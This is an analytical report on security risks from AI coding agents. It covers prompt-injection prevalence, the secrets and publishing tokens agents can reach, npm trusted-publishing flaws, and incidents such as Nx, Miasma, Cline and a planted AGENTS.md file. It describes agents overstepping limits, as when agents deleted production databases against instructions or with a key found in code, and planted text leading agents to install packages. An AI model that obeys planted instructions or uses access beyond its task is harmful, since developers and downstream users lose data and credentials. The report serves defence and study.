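That figure is a share of flagged cases, not of all skills, and the method works only when a skill has a surrounding GitHub project. ClawHub hosts skills itself, so the test may have excluded many of the malicious ones that Snyk found there. An attacker could also build a convincing project around a malicious skill. Holzbauer and colleagues also found that outsiders could take over seven abandoned projects that marketplaces still linked to, along with the 121 skills in them. A scan of a skill's contents would miss this danger.

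Scanners also miss skills that people would want to examine. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three scanners on ClawHub and found that they disagreed about 38% of the 61,990 skills that all three had assessed. Two experienced reviewers then judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. Individual scanners had flagged between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention. The 180 came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, so the rates may differ across the whole registry.

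### How attacks can be rare and still succeed often

The census's finding of one attack in 3.3 million items is consistent with the 41% to 84% success rates that Liu and colleagues measured, because the census estimates the share of material that is malicious, while the experiments measure the chance that an agent follows malicious material it has read. An agent that read 10,000 items chosen at random would have about a 0.3% chance of encountering a hidden attack. Even if 84% of attacks worked, its chance of being hijacked would be about 0.25%.

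Real agents, however, don't read a random selection. Four of the 43 attacks were filed on the Gemini CLI project between March and August 2026. An agent that sorts every issue there would have read all four, so its risk depended almost entirely on how it responded to them.

The two figures also cover attacks in different places. Liu and colleagues planted their instructions in rules files, which the census did not search. The replay is a better guide to the attacks found in issues and pull requests. In the replay, the success rate with newer models was between 0% and 19%.

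The census probably undercounts attacks, because it covered only hidden text. An attacker can make the request in plain view, as in Invariant's demonstration with GitHub's MCP server. The census also excluded source code, commit messages and private projects, and it covered few comments. The reviewers never saw attacks that the screening models had missed. A search for instructions would also miss poisoned tests like those in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

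How common attacks are can also change much faster than how vulnerable agents are to them. One account posted a quarter of the 43 attacks in one day, and anyone with a script could post thousands.

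## What an agent can reach: secrets, signing keys and release systems

The harm a hijacked agent can do depends on a chain of permissions. A command it runs on a laptop may be able to read a token, the token may let anyone who has it publish a package, and the package then runs on other people's machines, which have tokens of their own. An agent has the same permissions when nobody has attacked it, so accidents are also good evidence of what agents can reach.

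### What a command on a laptop can read

An agent's commands inherit the environment variables of the terminal where the developer started it, unless the harness removes some of them. Suppose a developer sets a database password in the terminal for one program and later starts an agent from the same terminal. The agent's test command can then read the password, and so can any library the tests load.

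Commands can also read files. According to Docker, credential-stealing programs usually look for .env files (where many projects keep passwords and settings), SSH keys, cloud configuration, npm and GitHub tokens, and cryptocurrency wallets. An agent without a sandbox can read all of these.

| Secret | Usual place | What it can give access to |
|---|---|---|
| Database password | Environment variable or .env file | The data, including customers' data if the database is a live one |
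| Cloud credentials | Home directory | Servers, storage and sometimes backups |
| SSH key | Home directory | Other machines and code-hosting accounts |
| GitHub token | Home directory or environment variable | Source code, and through it the build pipeline |
| npm token | Home directory | Publishing packages under the developer's name |

A sandbox that limits the agent to the project folder protects the home directory but not a .env file in the project. The Hacker News' *Secrets Sprawl Is an Identity Problem* (2026) notes that an agent may read such a file during normal work, even when the task doesn't involve the password inside.

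GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analyses data that a worm called Shai-Hulud 2 collected from 6,943 machines in late 2025. The data contained 33,185 different secrets, and at least 3,760 still worked when GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting secrets, checked them. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so a developer who deletes one copy has probably left several others.

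Some machines held far more secrets than others. GitGuardian's chart shows that 56% of the machines held ten or fewer, while 405 held more than a hundred. These figures are only a rough guide to developers' laptops, because 59% of the machines were running build jobs.

### What a build job can reach

GitHub gives each build job a new repository token that expires when the job ends. The job also receives any stored secrets that the project's workflow file passes to it. It can also have permission to request an identity token, a signed statement of which project, workflow and commit the job is running.

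The identity token lets a job prove its identity to an outside service, so the project doesn't have to store a password for that service. According to Vectra AI's *Shai-Hulud Part 2*, the job gets the token from a local address, and the token expires within minutes. If an agent runs in a job that is allowed to request identity tokens, the agent's commands can usually request one too. An agent that only sorts bug reports could therefore reach the release system if the project's maintainers put bug sorting and releases in the same job.

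### What a signature proves

A publisher signs a program by computing a hash of the file and using a private key to produce a signature for that hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone who could use the private key signed this exact file, and that the file has not changed since. It does not show that the code is harmless or that the publisher meant to release it.

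A provenance record is a signed statement that names the project, workflow and commit used to build a package. Users can check it to detect a package that an attacker built elsewhere and published with a stolen token. But if the attacker gets malicious code into the project's own pipeline, the malicious package will have an accurate record.

This happened in May 2026 to TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. Security Horror (2026), a personal blog, notes that the malicious versions came from the usual workflow, branch and repository. Their provenance was valid and would not have warned a user.

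In June, attackers published malicious versions of more than 30 Red Hat packages, also with valid provenance. Proulx (2026) explains in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* that the provenance records named a temporary branch that nobody had checked. Users could have rejected those packages by comparing the branch with the one Red Hat normally used, but the same check would not have caught the TanStack packages.

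Malicious packages with valid provenance kept appearing. *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Socket, 2026) reports ten such versions of one package in August. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another compromised package in September.

### Stealing a key or asking for a signature

Some publishers keep their signing key in a file, which an attacker who controls an agent may be able to copy. Others keep it in a service or hardware device that signs files on request but never releases the key, so the attacker can only request signatures.

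| | Attacker has copied the key | Attacker can request signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker can sign | On any computer | Only through an account or job that the service trusts |
| How long this lasts | Until users' software stops accepting the key | Until the publisher cuts off the account or job |
| What the publisher can see | Nothing, until a signed file turns up | Each request, if the service keeps a log |
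| What the publisher must replace | The key, which may also affect genuine releases | The access that the attacker used |

A signing service makes an attack shorter and easier to investigate. It doesn't help the people who install the malicious release, because the release still has a valid signature, and an attacker may need only one signature.

SSH keys on a laptop raise the same issue. Many developers use a helper program that keeps an unlocked SSH key in memory and uses it whenever another program needs to log in. An agent's command can then log in to a server without reading the key file, so a rule that blocks access to the file would not prevent the login.

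### Trusted publishing and the npm flaw

npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, made trusted publishing generally available in July 2025. Socket notes that the launch came two weeks after attackers had hijacked popular packages by tricking maintainers into giving up their accounts. Trusted publishing replaces the long-lived tokens that projects used to store in their pipelines. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, describes how it works:

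1. The maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and workflow file may publish the package.
2. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token.
3. npm checks the token against the maintainer's setting.
4. If they match, npm exchanges the token for a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

The pipeline no longer stores an npm token that an attacker could steal. But anyone who can make the approved workflow run their own code can now publish the package, so access to the GitHub repository becomes more valuable. Proulx explains that npm accepted the malicious Red Hat packages because it checked the name of the workflow file but not the branch. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* says that filling in a field many maintainers leave blank would stop this type of release.

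In October 2026 Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in step 3. npm identified the repository by its name, not by the permanent number that GitHub assigns it and includes in the identity token. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, the old name could become available. Anyone who registered that name and added a workflow file with the right filename could publish new versions of the package without stealing anything.

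Bloom found more than 1,500 packages exposed in this way. GitHub reserves the names of some popular repositories after their owners' accounts disappear, but Bloom says it counted only names that anyone could claim. Its researchers carried out the whole attack on a package of their own. The malicious version had valid provenance naming the attacker's repository, which had taken the maintainer's old repository name, so a user who checked only the name would have seen the one they expected.

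Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. A new setting now expires after 48 hours if nobody has used it to publish, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub has not said whether it did the same for settings that maintainers had used before the fix. Bloom does not know whether any attacker exploited the flaw.

### From one token to other people's secrets

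Suppose a hijacked agent finds a token on a maintainer's laptop that can publish one npm package. How many other people's secrets could the attacker then steal?

How far the damage spreads depends mostly on how popular the package is. The packages Bloom identified have a little over a million downloads a month in total, which averages about 670 per package, or 22 a day. The blog Adventures in Nodeland warns maintainers of packages with more than 100 million downloads a week (about 14.3 million a day) that attackers are already targeting them.

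The example uses those download counts and GitGuardian's figures for secrets, along with these assumptions:

- npm accepts the token without a second check, such as a code from the maintainer's phone.
- The malicious version stays available for one day.
- One download in ten fetches the malicious version. The others fetch older versions, because many projects fix the exact versions they use.
- Half of those downloads are repeats on a machine that already has the malicious version.
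- The malicious code runs on every machine that installs it. This may be too pessimistic, since npm now blocks some risky behaviour by default, as Aleinikov (2026), in *npm Supply Chain Attack Mitigation That Actually Works*, discusses.
- The machines hold as many working secrets as those in GitGuardian's data. That is 0.54 per machine, of which 0.15 are GitHub tokens.

| Result after one day | Average package in Bloom's list | Package with 100 million weekly downloads |
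|---|---|---|
| All downloads | 22 | 14.3 million |
| Downloads of the malicious version | 2.2 | 1.43 million |
| Machines that run it | 1.1 | 714,000 |
| Working secrets on them | 0.6 | 387,000 |
| GitHub tokens among those secrets | 0.17 | 110,000 |

These counts already include the package's dependants (the projects and other packages that use it), because npm downloads the package whenever somebody installs one of them.

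The numbers for the popular package are probably much too high. Somebody would probably notice within hours, and if the version lasted two hours instead of a day, it would reach about 60,000 machines and 32,000 working secrets. Even 60,000 is far more than the 6,943 machines in GitGuardian's data, which came from a worm that spread through many packages. The share of downloads that fetch a new version within hours may be well below one in ten.

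The attack can continue if a stolen GitHub token gives access to another package. On these assumptions, a package that is malicious for one day needs about 3,900 downloads a month to yield one GitHub token on average. If only one token in ten can be used to release a package, it needs about 39,000 downloads a month to yield one usable token. A worm would therefore usually fail to spread from an average package on Bloom's list, though the person who installed the package could still lose everything on the machine.

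Agents also install packages, so they can be among the victims. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and nearly 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. It does not say how many of these packages people would have installed without agents. Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that Bloom blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages.

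### Secrets in published code

Attackers can get a machine's secrets without breaking into it if a developer has already published them. GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024.

GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. It identified the Claude Code commits by the co-author line that the tool adds, so the 3.2% figure excludes commits made with other agents and those where the developer removed the line.

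The claim that AI help doubles the leak rate needs several qualifications:

- The gap had closed by the end of the year. Claude Code commits peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August, about 2.4 times the human rate, but fell to 13 per 1,000 in December, about the same as the human rate.
- For much of the year, Claude Code commits were about twice as long as other commits. If leaks rise in proportion to the amount of code, length alone would explain most of the gap.
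- People who use Claude Code may differ from those who don't. Beginners, for example, may rely more on agents and also make more mistakes with passwords.
- GitGuardian's yearly and monthly figures don't quite fit together, because a rate of 3.2% for the whole year is higher than the rate in the worst month.

Articles were still repeating the doubled rate in September 2026, though GitGuardian's own December figures no longer supported it. Even so, agents may increase the total number of leaks by helping people write more code.

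GitGuardian also found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub. These are less than 0.1% of the year's total, but they often give direct access to data. Of the 2,117 that worked, about 14% were connection details for PostgreSQL databases. GitGuardian partly blames the setup guides for popular MCP servers, which have users paste a password or key straight into the file.

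Claude Code's permission settings have caused leaks too. When a user approves a command and chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code saves the command in a settings file. Any password in the command is saved with it, and a developer may then publish the file with the rest of the project. The security blogger behind ironPeak leaked database passwords and API keys this way.

The security company Apiiro searched public projects for such leaks. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports 1,122 secrets in the local settings files and 1,160 more in project histories, shared settings and saved conversations. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) gives a higher total of 2,539 secrets across 1,994 projects.

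GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones, so an agent working on a company's private code has a good chance of coming across one. GitGuardian also found that 64% of the secrets it confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

### Harm without an attacker

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit deleted a production database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to make changes. Nobody had hijacked the agent. It could still change the database because Lemkin's instruction did not revoke its permission.

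In a similar accident in April 2026, the startup PocketOS lost three months of customer data in nine seconds. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, reports that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus was doing a routine task when it found a key in the company's code. The agent used the key to reach the production database, then deleted the database and its backups.

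*« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, held Cursor and Claude Opus responsible, while many people online blamed Crane. Both sides have a point, since the agent should not have used a key it happened to find, and a key in ordinary source code should not have been able to delete the company's data and its backups. An attacker who hijacked the agent, or anyone else who found the key, could have done the same damage.

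Newer models have had accidents too. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database it had mistaken for a test one, and that the backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a case from August. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, describes one from September in which Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes. These reports show what agents can reach, but not how often they destroy data, because nobody reports the sessions in which nothing goes wrong.

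Agents can also expose secrets by accident. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file while reviewing code in late 2026. It read all of the computer's variables instead and printed live passwords.

If a command prints a password, the harness normally sends it to the company that runs the model. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*, describes a test in which the security company Dragos put decoy credentials into about two million prompts to AI services. Third parties later used some of the credentials. Some of these cases involved marketplaces that offer access to models, so the result may not apply to a developer who deals directly with a major provider.

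In the largest accidental leak, agents published internal screenshots from more than 300 organisations, including billing records, as Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*. Glow, the security company that discovered the leak, traced it to GitHub's command-line program, which could not attach images to a private proposal. Developers had asked their agents for before-and-after pictures of a change. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, explains that the agents instead created public repositories for the images and linked to them.

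The agents could do this because the developers' GitHub logins let them create public repositories. In 93% of cases the repository was under an employee's personal account, where a company that checks only its own GitHub projects would not find it.

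## Recorded attacks on developers' machines

Attackers have been reaching developers through coding agents and their add-ons since at least July 2025. Some attacks depended on the agent following planted instructions, while in others the attackers only gave ordinary malware the agent's familiar name.

### Amazon Q: a destructive prompt in an official release

In July 2025 an attacker got a malicious change into the public source code of Amazon Q's extension for the VS Code editor. In its security bulletin, Amazon traced the access to an overly permissive GitHub token in its build system. Amazon then published the change in version 1.84.0.

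The code added to the extension was meant to start Amazon Q's command-line agent with approvals turned off and prompt it to delete the developer's files and cloud resources. The agent would have used the developer's own credentials to delete the cloud resources. The extension had been installed more than 950,000 times, but that figure counts all installs over time, not the number of people who received this version.

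After security researchers reported the change, Amazon investigated and replaced the release with version 1.85.0. It said a syntax error had stopped the code from running and that no customer had lost anything. The attacker told the news site 404 Media that the code was deliberately defective, as a protest against Amazon's security. The prompt did no known damage, so the case doesn't show whether the agent would have obeyed it.

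### Nx: malware that asked agents for help

Nx is a popular set of tools for building JavaScript projects. On 26 August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of it on npm using a publishing token they had stolen through a flaw in the project's build pipeline. The versions stayed up for a few hours, until users noticed and npm removed them.

An install script collected GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It also checked whether the machine had Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with permission checks off and prompted it to search the disk for files worth stealing. The script then published the results in a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account.

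The cloud security company Wiz counted 2,180 affected GitHub accounts and 7,200 repositories, including private ones that the attackers later made public with stolen tokens. GitGuardian found 2,349 different secrets in the published data. Wiz also found that the attackers reworded their prompt between versions and that some agents refused it. It is unclear how many of the secrets the attackers would have missed without an agent to find the files.

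### postmark-mcp: a useful add-on that turned hostile

An npm package called postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service. Its developer had no connection with Postmark. The first fifteen versions worked as described, but in September 2025 the developer added one line that sent a hidden copy of every message to an outside address. Those messages could have included password resets, invoices and customers' details.

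The security company Koi discovered the change when its software flagged the new version's behaviour. The developer then deleted the package from npm, but this did not protect people who had already installed it.

Koi estimated that the package had exposed about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each at a different organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. If only one download in fifty were in active use, the estimate would fall to 30 organisations. Postmark had never published the package, so it could not count the victims from its own records.

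### Miasma: a worm in the project folder

A worm is malware that copies itself from one victim to the next. Miasma belongs to a family of worms that steal developers' credentials, and it spread in June 2026 through both npm packages and project folders.

Earlier malware in the same family had already changed agents' settings. Hive Security reports that a wave on 19 May infected 323 npm packages and added Claude Code hooks and VS Code tasks (commands the editor can run when a folder opens) so that the malware would survive. Removing the package did not remove the hooks. According to EarlyTerms' *Miasma (worm)*, Miasma itself began on 1 June with the malicious Red Hat packages that carried valid provenance.

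On 3 June the attackers published another 57 malicious packages and began changing projects on GitHub directly. *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes a commit to the project mantine-datatable and four related projects. The commit's title described it as a dependency update and included a standard marker that makes GitHub skip automated checks. The commit updated no dependencies, but added a 4.3 MB program and set five developer tools to start it.

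The worm then spread in this way, as Fogel (2026), in *Your agents answer to Hades*, describes for a later version:

1. A developer downloads an infected project and opens it in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or VS Code.
2. A hook or task in the project's settings starts the malicious program with the developer's permissions. The developer does not have to install a package.
3. The program looks for credentials. The CyberSec Guru's *Miasma Worm Weaponizes AI Coding Agents* lists those for npm, GitHub, Kubernetes and the three largest cloud services.
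4. With a stolen GitHub token, the worm commits the same files to every repository the victim can change.

Fogel reports that several of the hooks ran without an approval prompt. This fits Mindgard's finding that agents don't show another one when a trusted project's settings change.

Dataminr confirmed that the attackers planted a Cursor rules file in addition to the worm's hooks. The file can do harm only if the model follows it. Code published later that appears to be Miasma's own covers 15 tools, but Dataminr had confirmed injected files for only three of them in the wave of 5 June.

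Microsoft was the best-known victim. According to Forkast, the attackers used a compromised contributor's account to add five files to Azure/durabletask, one of Microsoft's public projects, and backdated the commit to 2020. GitHub then disabled 73 Microsoft repositories. The CyberSec Guru dates the shutdown to 3 June, but LucidShark's *Miasma Worm* dates both the commit and the shutdown to 5 June.

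Fogel writes that the worm "reached" all 73 repositories. But a company may shut down a repository as a precaution, so fewer may have contained the worm. LucidShark counts more than 113 compromised repositories across all owners. Neither figure measures how many developers opened an infected project or lost a secret.

The attackers' identity is uncertain too. LucidShark attributes the campaign to a group called TeamPCP, but EarlyTerms reports that TeamPCP had published the code of an earlier worm on 12 May, so by June anyone could have built on it.

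### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026, Forever Security's monitoring software stopped a coding agent on a customer's machine from installing function-color, an npm package already known to be malicious. The company's *Markdown Is the New Executable* traces the install command to an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the agent was working.

*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes a malicious instruction file of about 13 KB that looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. The file contained instructions for Codex to change its machine-wide settings, register an MCP server chosen by the attacker, and install a package. Codex follows such a file only in a folder it trusts, but the Downloads folder counts as trusted once the user has worked there.

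Forever stopped the installation before any of the package's code ran, so nothing is known to have been stolen. Nobody knows how the file got into the folder. It may have come from a website, which can save a file to Downloads without a click and choose its name. Forever showed that an attack could start this way. Another program on the machine could also have written the file, in which case the attacker already had access to the machine.

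Forever then ran the attack in an isolated virtual machine. Codex started the program named in the file in more than 90% of attempts, although most of these used a harmless program that opened the calculator. The researchers also wrote a similar CLAUDE.md file for Claude Code. In about half the tests, Claude Code changed its own settings and sent its requests to the researchers' server, which exposed the user's login token. Nobody has found this CLAUDE.md file on a victim's machine.

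The share of developers at risk is harder to judge. Forever reports that about half of its customers run an agent inside Downloads. Each customer is a company, so one employee who did this once could be enough to count. The same report says that half of companies have employees who use such agents at all. Both figures can be right only if nearly every company with agents has someone running one in Downloads. *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that nobody has checked Forever's numbers independently. It adds that since September Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md if the folder has no CLAUDE.md, so one planted file can now reach users of both products.

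OpenAI and Anthropic could guard against malicious rules files, although Forever argues that they have nothing to patch because an agent that follows AGENTS.md is working as intended. A harness could refuse to load rules files from Downloads, or ask the user when a new one appears in a folder they have already trusted. Mindgard's proposal to store a fingerprint of a project's approved configuration would offer similar protection if it covered rules files.

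### The tampered Claude Code extension

For about eleven hours on 29 October 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace served malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. The attacker did not break into Anthropic. In Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published two weeks later, the company traced the attack to a key it had issued to Fireworks AI, a supplier that ran models for it. Radar Digital's *Cursor reveals origin of the attack on the Claude Code extension* (2026) sets out the steps:

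1. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker used it to copy data from storage that the two companies shared.
2. The storage held records of past coding-agent sessions, kept for training models. Some of the records contained credentials that nobody had removed.
3. With those credentials, the attacker got into some of the internal services that Cursor used.
4. Data from these systems included another credential, which let the attacker place the malicious copies directly in the cache that serves the marketplace.

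The copies had the genuine extension's name and identifier, so even a careful user would have seen nothing wrong. Cursor also updates extensions automatically by default. The malicious code ran as soon as the extension loaded, even if the user had not started Claude Code.

According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the code sent the attacker the names of the computer and user, the email address in the Git settings, the public internet address, and the names of environment variables, but not their values, which is where passwords would be. It also added the attacker's SSH key and tried to open a lasting connection through which the attacker could log in. The connection failed on most machines because the code had errors and the extension lacked administrator rights.

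Removing the extension did not remove the attacker's key or the scripts that kept retrying the connection. Cursor had the attacker's server taken offline and told affected users to replace any credentials on their machines, because the attacker could later have used the back door to steal more than the short list of data already collected.

Cursor said at most 5,000 users were affected. That is how many requested the cached versions, and some of them may not have run the code. Radar Digital reports that the attacker's earlier access separately exposed API credentials belonging to fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers, and agent records from fewer than 0.05% of users who had not turned on the product's Privacy Mode.

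Cursor later said that the attacker had written to the cache and bypassed the publishing process. Early accounts had wrongly said that the malicious version came from Anthropic's official account on the marketplace. The chief technology officer of Phorion, a security company that analysed the code, told Ars Technica this, and one researcher headlined a post "Anthropic hacked". Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, reports that Microsoft found no malicious copies in its own marketplace or on npm. Cursor blocked the attacker's last known activity on 1 November.

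### What the agent contributed

An agent can have one of four roles in an attack. It is the target if the attacker plants text and relies on the agent to obey it. It is a tool if malware that is already running starts the agent to do some of the work. It is a carrier if its settings or connections deliver the attacker's code or the victim's data, with no need to mislead the model. It is bait if the attacker only uses its name to lure victims.

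| Incident | Agent's main role | Could ordinary malware have done the same harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | Tool | Yes. The extension could have deleted the files itself |
| Nx | Tool | Mostly. The install script stole many secrets without an agent |
| postmark-mcp | Carrier | Yes. Any email library could have copied the messages |
| Miasma | Carrier | Mostly. Packages, editor tasks and test commands also started the worm |
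| Instruction file in Downloads | Target | Not with a text file alone, which does nothing until an agent reads it |
| Tampered Claude Code extension | Bait | Yes. Any popular extension would have served |

In the Nx attack, the agent's search probably helped the attackers most on unusual machines, where a fixed script would miss files. The Miasma worm could also start through the agents' settings files. This put developers at risk when they opened a project only to read it, not to install or run anything, although VS Code's tasks created a similar risk without any AI.

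A malicious email library would have worked the same way as postmark-mcp. But agents may have exposed more people by giving them a reason to install a stranger's program and connect it to their company's email.

The tampered extension fits its category least well because the malware used Claude Code only as a disguise. However, the attacker reached the marketplace partly because coding agents had left passwords in their session records. Companies that keep these records for training therefore have another store of secrets to protect.

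Prompt injection, the attack researchers have tested most, caused little of the recorded harm. Only two cases, Amazon Q and the file in Downloads, depended mainly on an agent following the attacker's text, and neither is known to have harmed anyone. The thefts came mostly from programs that ran with the developer's permissions. Postmark-mcp, the tampered extension and Miasma's hooks would have worked even if the model had ignored every planted instruction.

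Install scripts and stolen publishing tokens already give attackers what they want, so they have had little reason to switch to injection, which sometimes fails. That doesn't mean they can't make it work. Injection could become more attractive as registries and operating systems block more of the older methods.

### What case reports leave out

Case reports cover only the attacks that somebody discovers, and ordinary malware is easier to discover than a sentence planted to mislead an agent. Researchers can find a malicious package by scanning a registry. A planted sentence that leads an agent to send out one key may leave only a session that looks normal. Forever noticed the file in Downloads because the package it named was already on a list of known malware. If the package had been new, the attack might have succeeded unnoticed.

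Malicious settings files can go undetected for days. Google Cloud describes one in a project presented as a coding challenge. The file contained a task that downloaded and ran an attacker's code when the user opened the folder. On 19 March, someone submitted the file to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many security products, and for several days none of them flagged it. Google linked the file to a known group of attackers but did not report a number of victims.

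Most victim counts come from companies that sell protection, and the counts measure different things. Wiz counted accounts with stolen data, Cursor counted requests for a file, and Koi multiplied downloads by assumed values. Ranking the incidents by these numbers would be misleading, because the 2,180 accounts in the Nx attack demonstrably had data stolen, while Cursor's larger figure of 5,000 includes people who may have lost nothing.

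The reports also don't give the number of developers or sessions that could have been affected, so they can't show a developer's chance of being attacked in a given year. Estimating how much agents add to that chance would also require comparing developers who use agents with similar developers who don't, since both groups install npm packages and editor extensions.

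## Recorded attacks on agents in build pipelines

An agent in a build pipeline can be exposed to the most attackers and also do the most widespread damage. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue, and the agent may read it automatically with nobody watching. The same pipeline may hold the credentials used to publish the software. The attacker also decides when the agent runs and can open another issue if the first one fails, whereas an attack on a laptop has to wait for a developer to open the right project.

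Many projects have such an agent. A workflow file tells GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service, what to run and when. In September 2026, *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that referred to Anthropic's component for running Claude Code, 2,200 that referred to OpenAI's for Codex and 1,600 that referred to Google's for Gemini CLI.

### From an issue to a published package

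Suppose a project uses an agent to sort new issues. An attacker who wants to publish a malicious version of the project's package has to complete four steps, and a different setting could block each one.

| Link | What happens | Setting that could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Issue to agent | A stranger opens an issue, and the workflow starts the agent | Start the agent only for people who can already change the project |
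| Agent to command | The issue's text leads the model to request a harmful command | Give the agent no shell, only tools for reading issues and choosing from a fixed list of labels |
| Command to token | The command reads a token, or leaves something behind that a release job will run | Keep secrets out of the job, and share no stored files with release jobs |
| Token to package | The attacker publishes a new version | Use trusted publishing instead of long-lived tokens, and have a person approve each release |

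The first setting is the simplest, but it defeats the purpose of an agent that sorts issues filed by strangers. A project that wants such an agent has to rely on the other three settings.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, used a program to trace outsiders' text through 13,392 workflows with AI components, looking for those in which nothing blocked an attack. Reviewers judged 496 of the workflows (3.7%) exploitable, 429 of them through issue text. The possible harm ranged from applying a false label to running commands. The judgements came from reviewing the workflows, so these counts don't measure how often a current model would follow the attacker's text.

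In 419 of the 496, the attacker could influence a later script through the model's answer. OpenAI's Codex project had a workflow of this type. Codex read each new issue and returned a list of labels, and a second job applied them. Even an agent with no tools can cause harm this way if the script uses its answer without checking it.

Wang and colleagues advise giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps the text out of the workflow's instructions, but the model still reads it. The security company Aikido found in tests that if strangers could start Claude Code, attackers could almost always get a privileged token out of it, even when Claude fetched the text itself.

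### Cline: what the researcher showed

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install as an editor extension or as a command-line program from npm. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude answered and sorted new issues. They let Claude run shell commands and turned off the check that allows only people with write access to start it. The workflow copied each issue's title into the prompt.

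The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw within days. Khan's *Clinejection* describes testing the first two steps of the attack on a copy of Cline's project. The title of a test issue presented installing a package as routine setup. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt, and the package's install script ran Khan's code.

Opus 4.5 had been the most resistant model in Gray Swan's competition, but Khan needed only one text that worked. The model also had few signs of an attack to detect, because the harmful code was in the package, not the issue.

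The sorting job's repository token could edit issues but not code, and the only other secret the job could reach directly was Cline's Anthropic API key. But the job could also write to a cache, where GitHub Actions stores files so that later jobs don't have to download them again. Cline's nightly release job took its libraries from the same cache. Khan explained how an attacker could replace those libraries and wait for the nightly job to run them, which would give the attacker's code access to the publishing tokens. Khan did not try this on Cline.

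The tokens for nightly releases could also publish Cline's main releases, because the two extension marketplaces tie a token to the publisher and Cline used one npm package for both kinds of release. The extension had recently passed five million installs, and many copies update automatically.

### Cline: what the attacker did

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, sent three more messages and got no substantive reply. Khan published it on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

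Somebody else had probably got in by then. Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly jobs failed in a way that matches a cache-poisoning tool Khan had released earlier. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have working npm and OpenVSX tokens for Cline. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all the old tokens.

According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, staff had deleted the wrong npm token, and the npm page they used to check their work did not list the exposed one. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Besides the version number, the only change was an added install script that also installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent. About eight hours later, Cline published a clean version and revoked the right token. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack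 Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time. Some of these may have been repeat downloads or downloads by automated jobs.

Cline says that nobody received malicious code and that the attacker took no user data, but OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, classes the release as malicious. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the impact was low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the script did not start OpenClaw's background service. The impact was low only because the attacker chose a harmless addition, and the attacker could have used the same token to deliver a program that steals passwords.

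| Link | Khan | The attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Issue to command | Demonstrated in a copy of the project | Likely, but Khan could not confirm it |
| Command to token | Described, not tried on Cline | The failed nightly jobs suggest a poisoned cache |
| Token to package | Described, not tried | Published version 2.3.0 |

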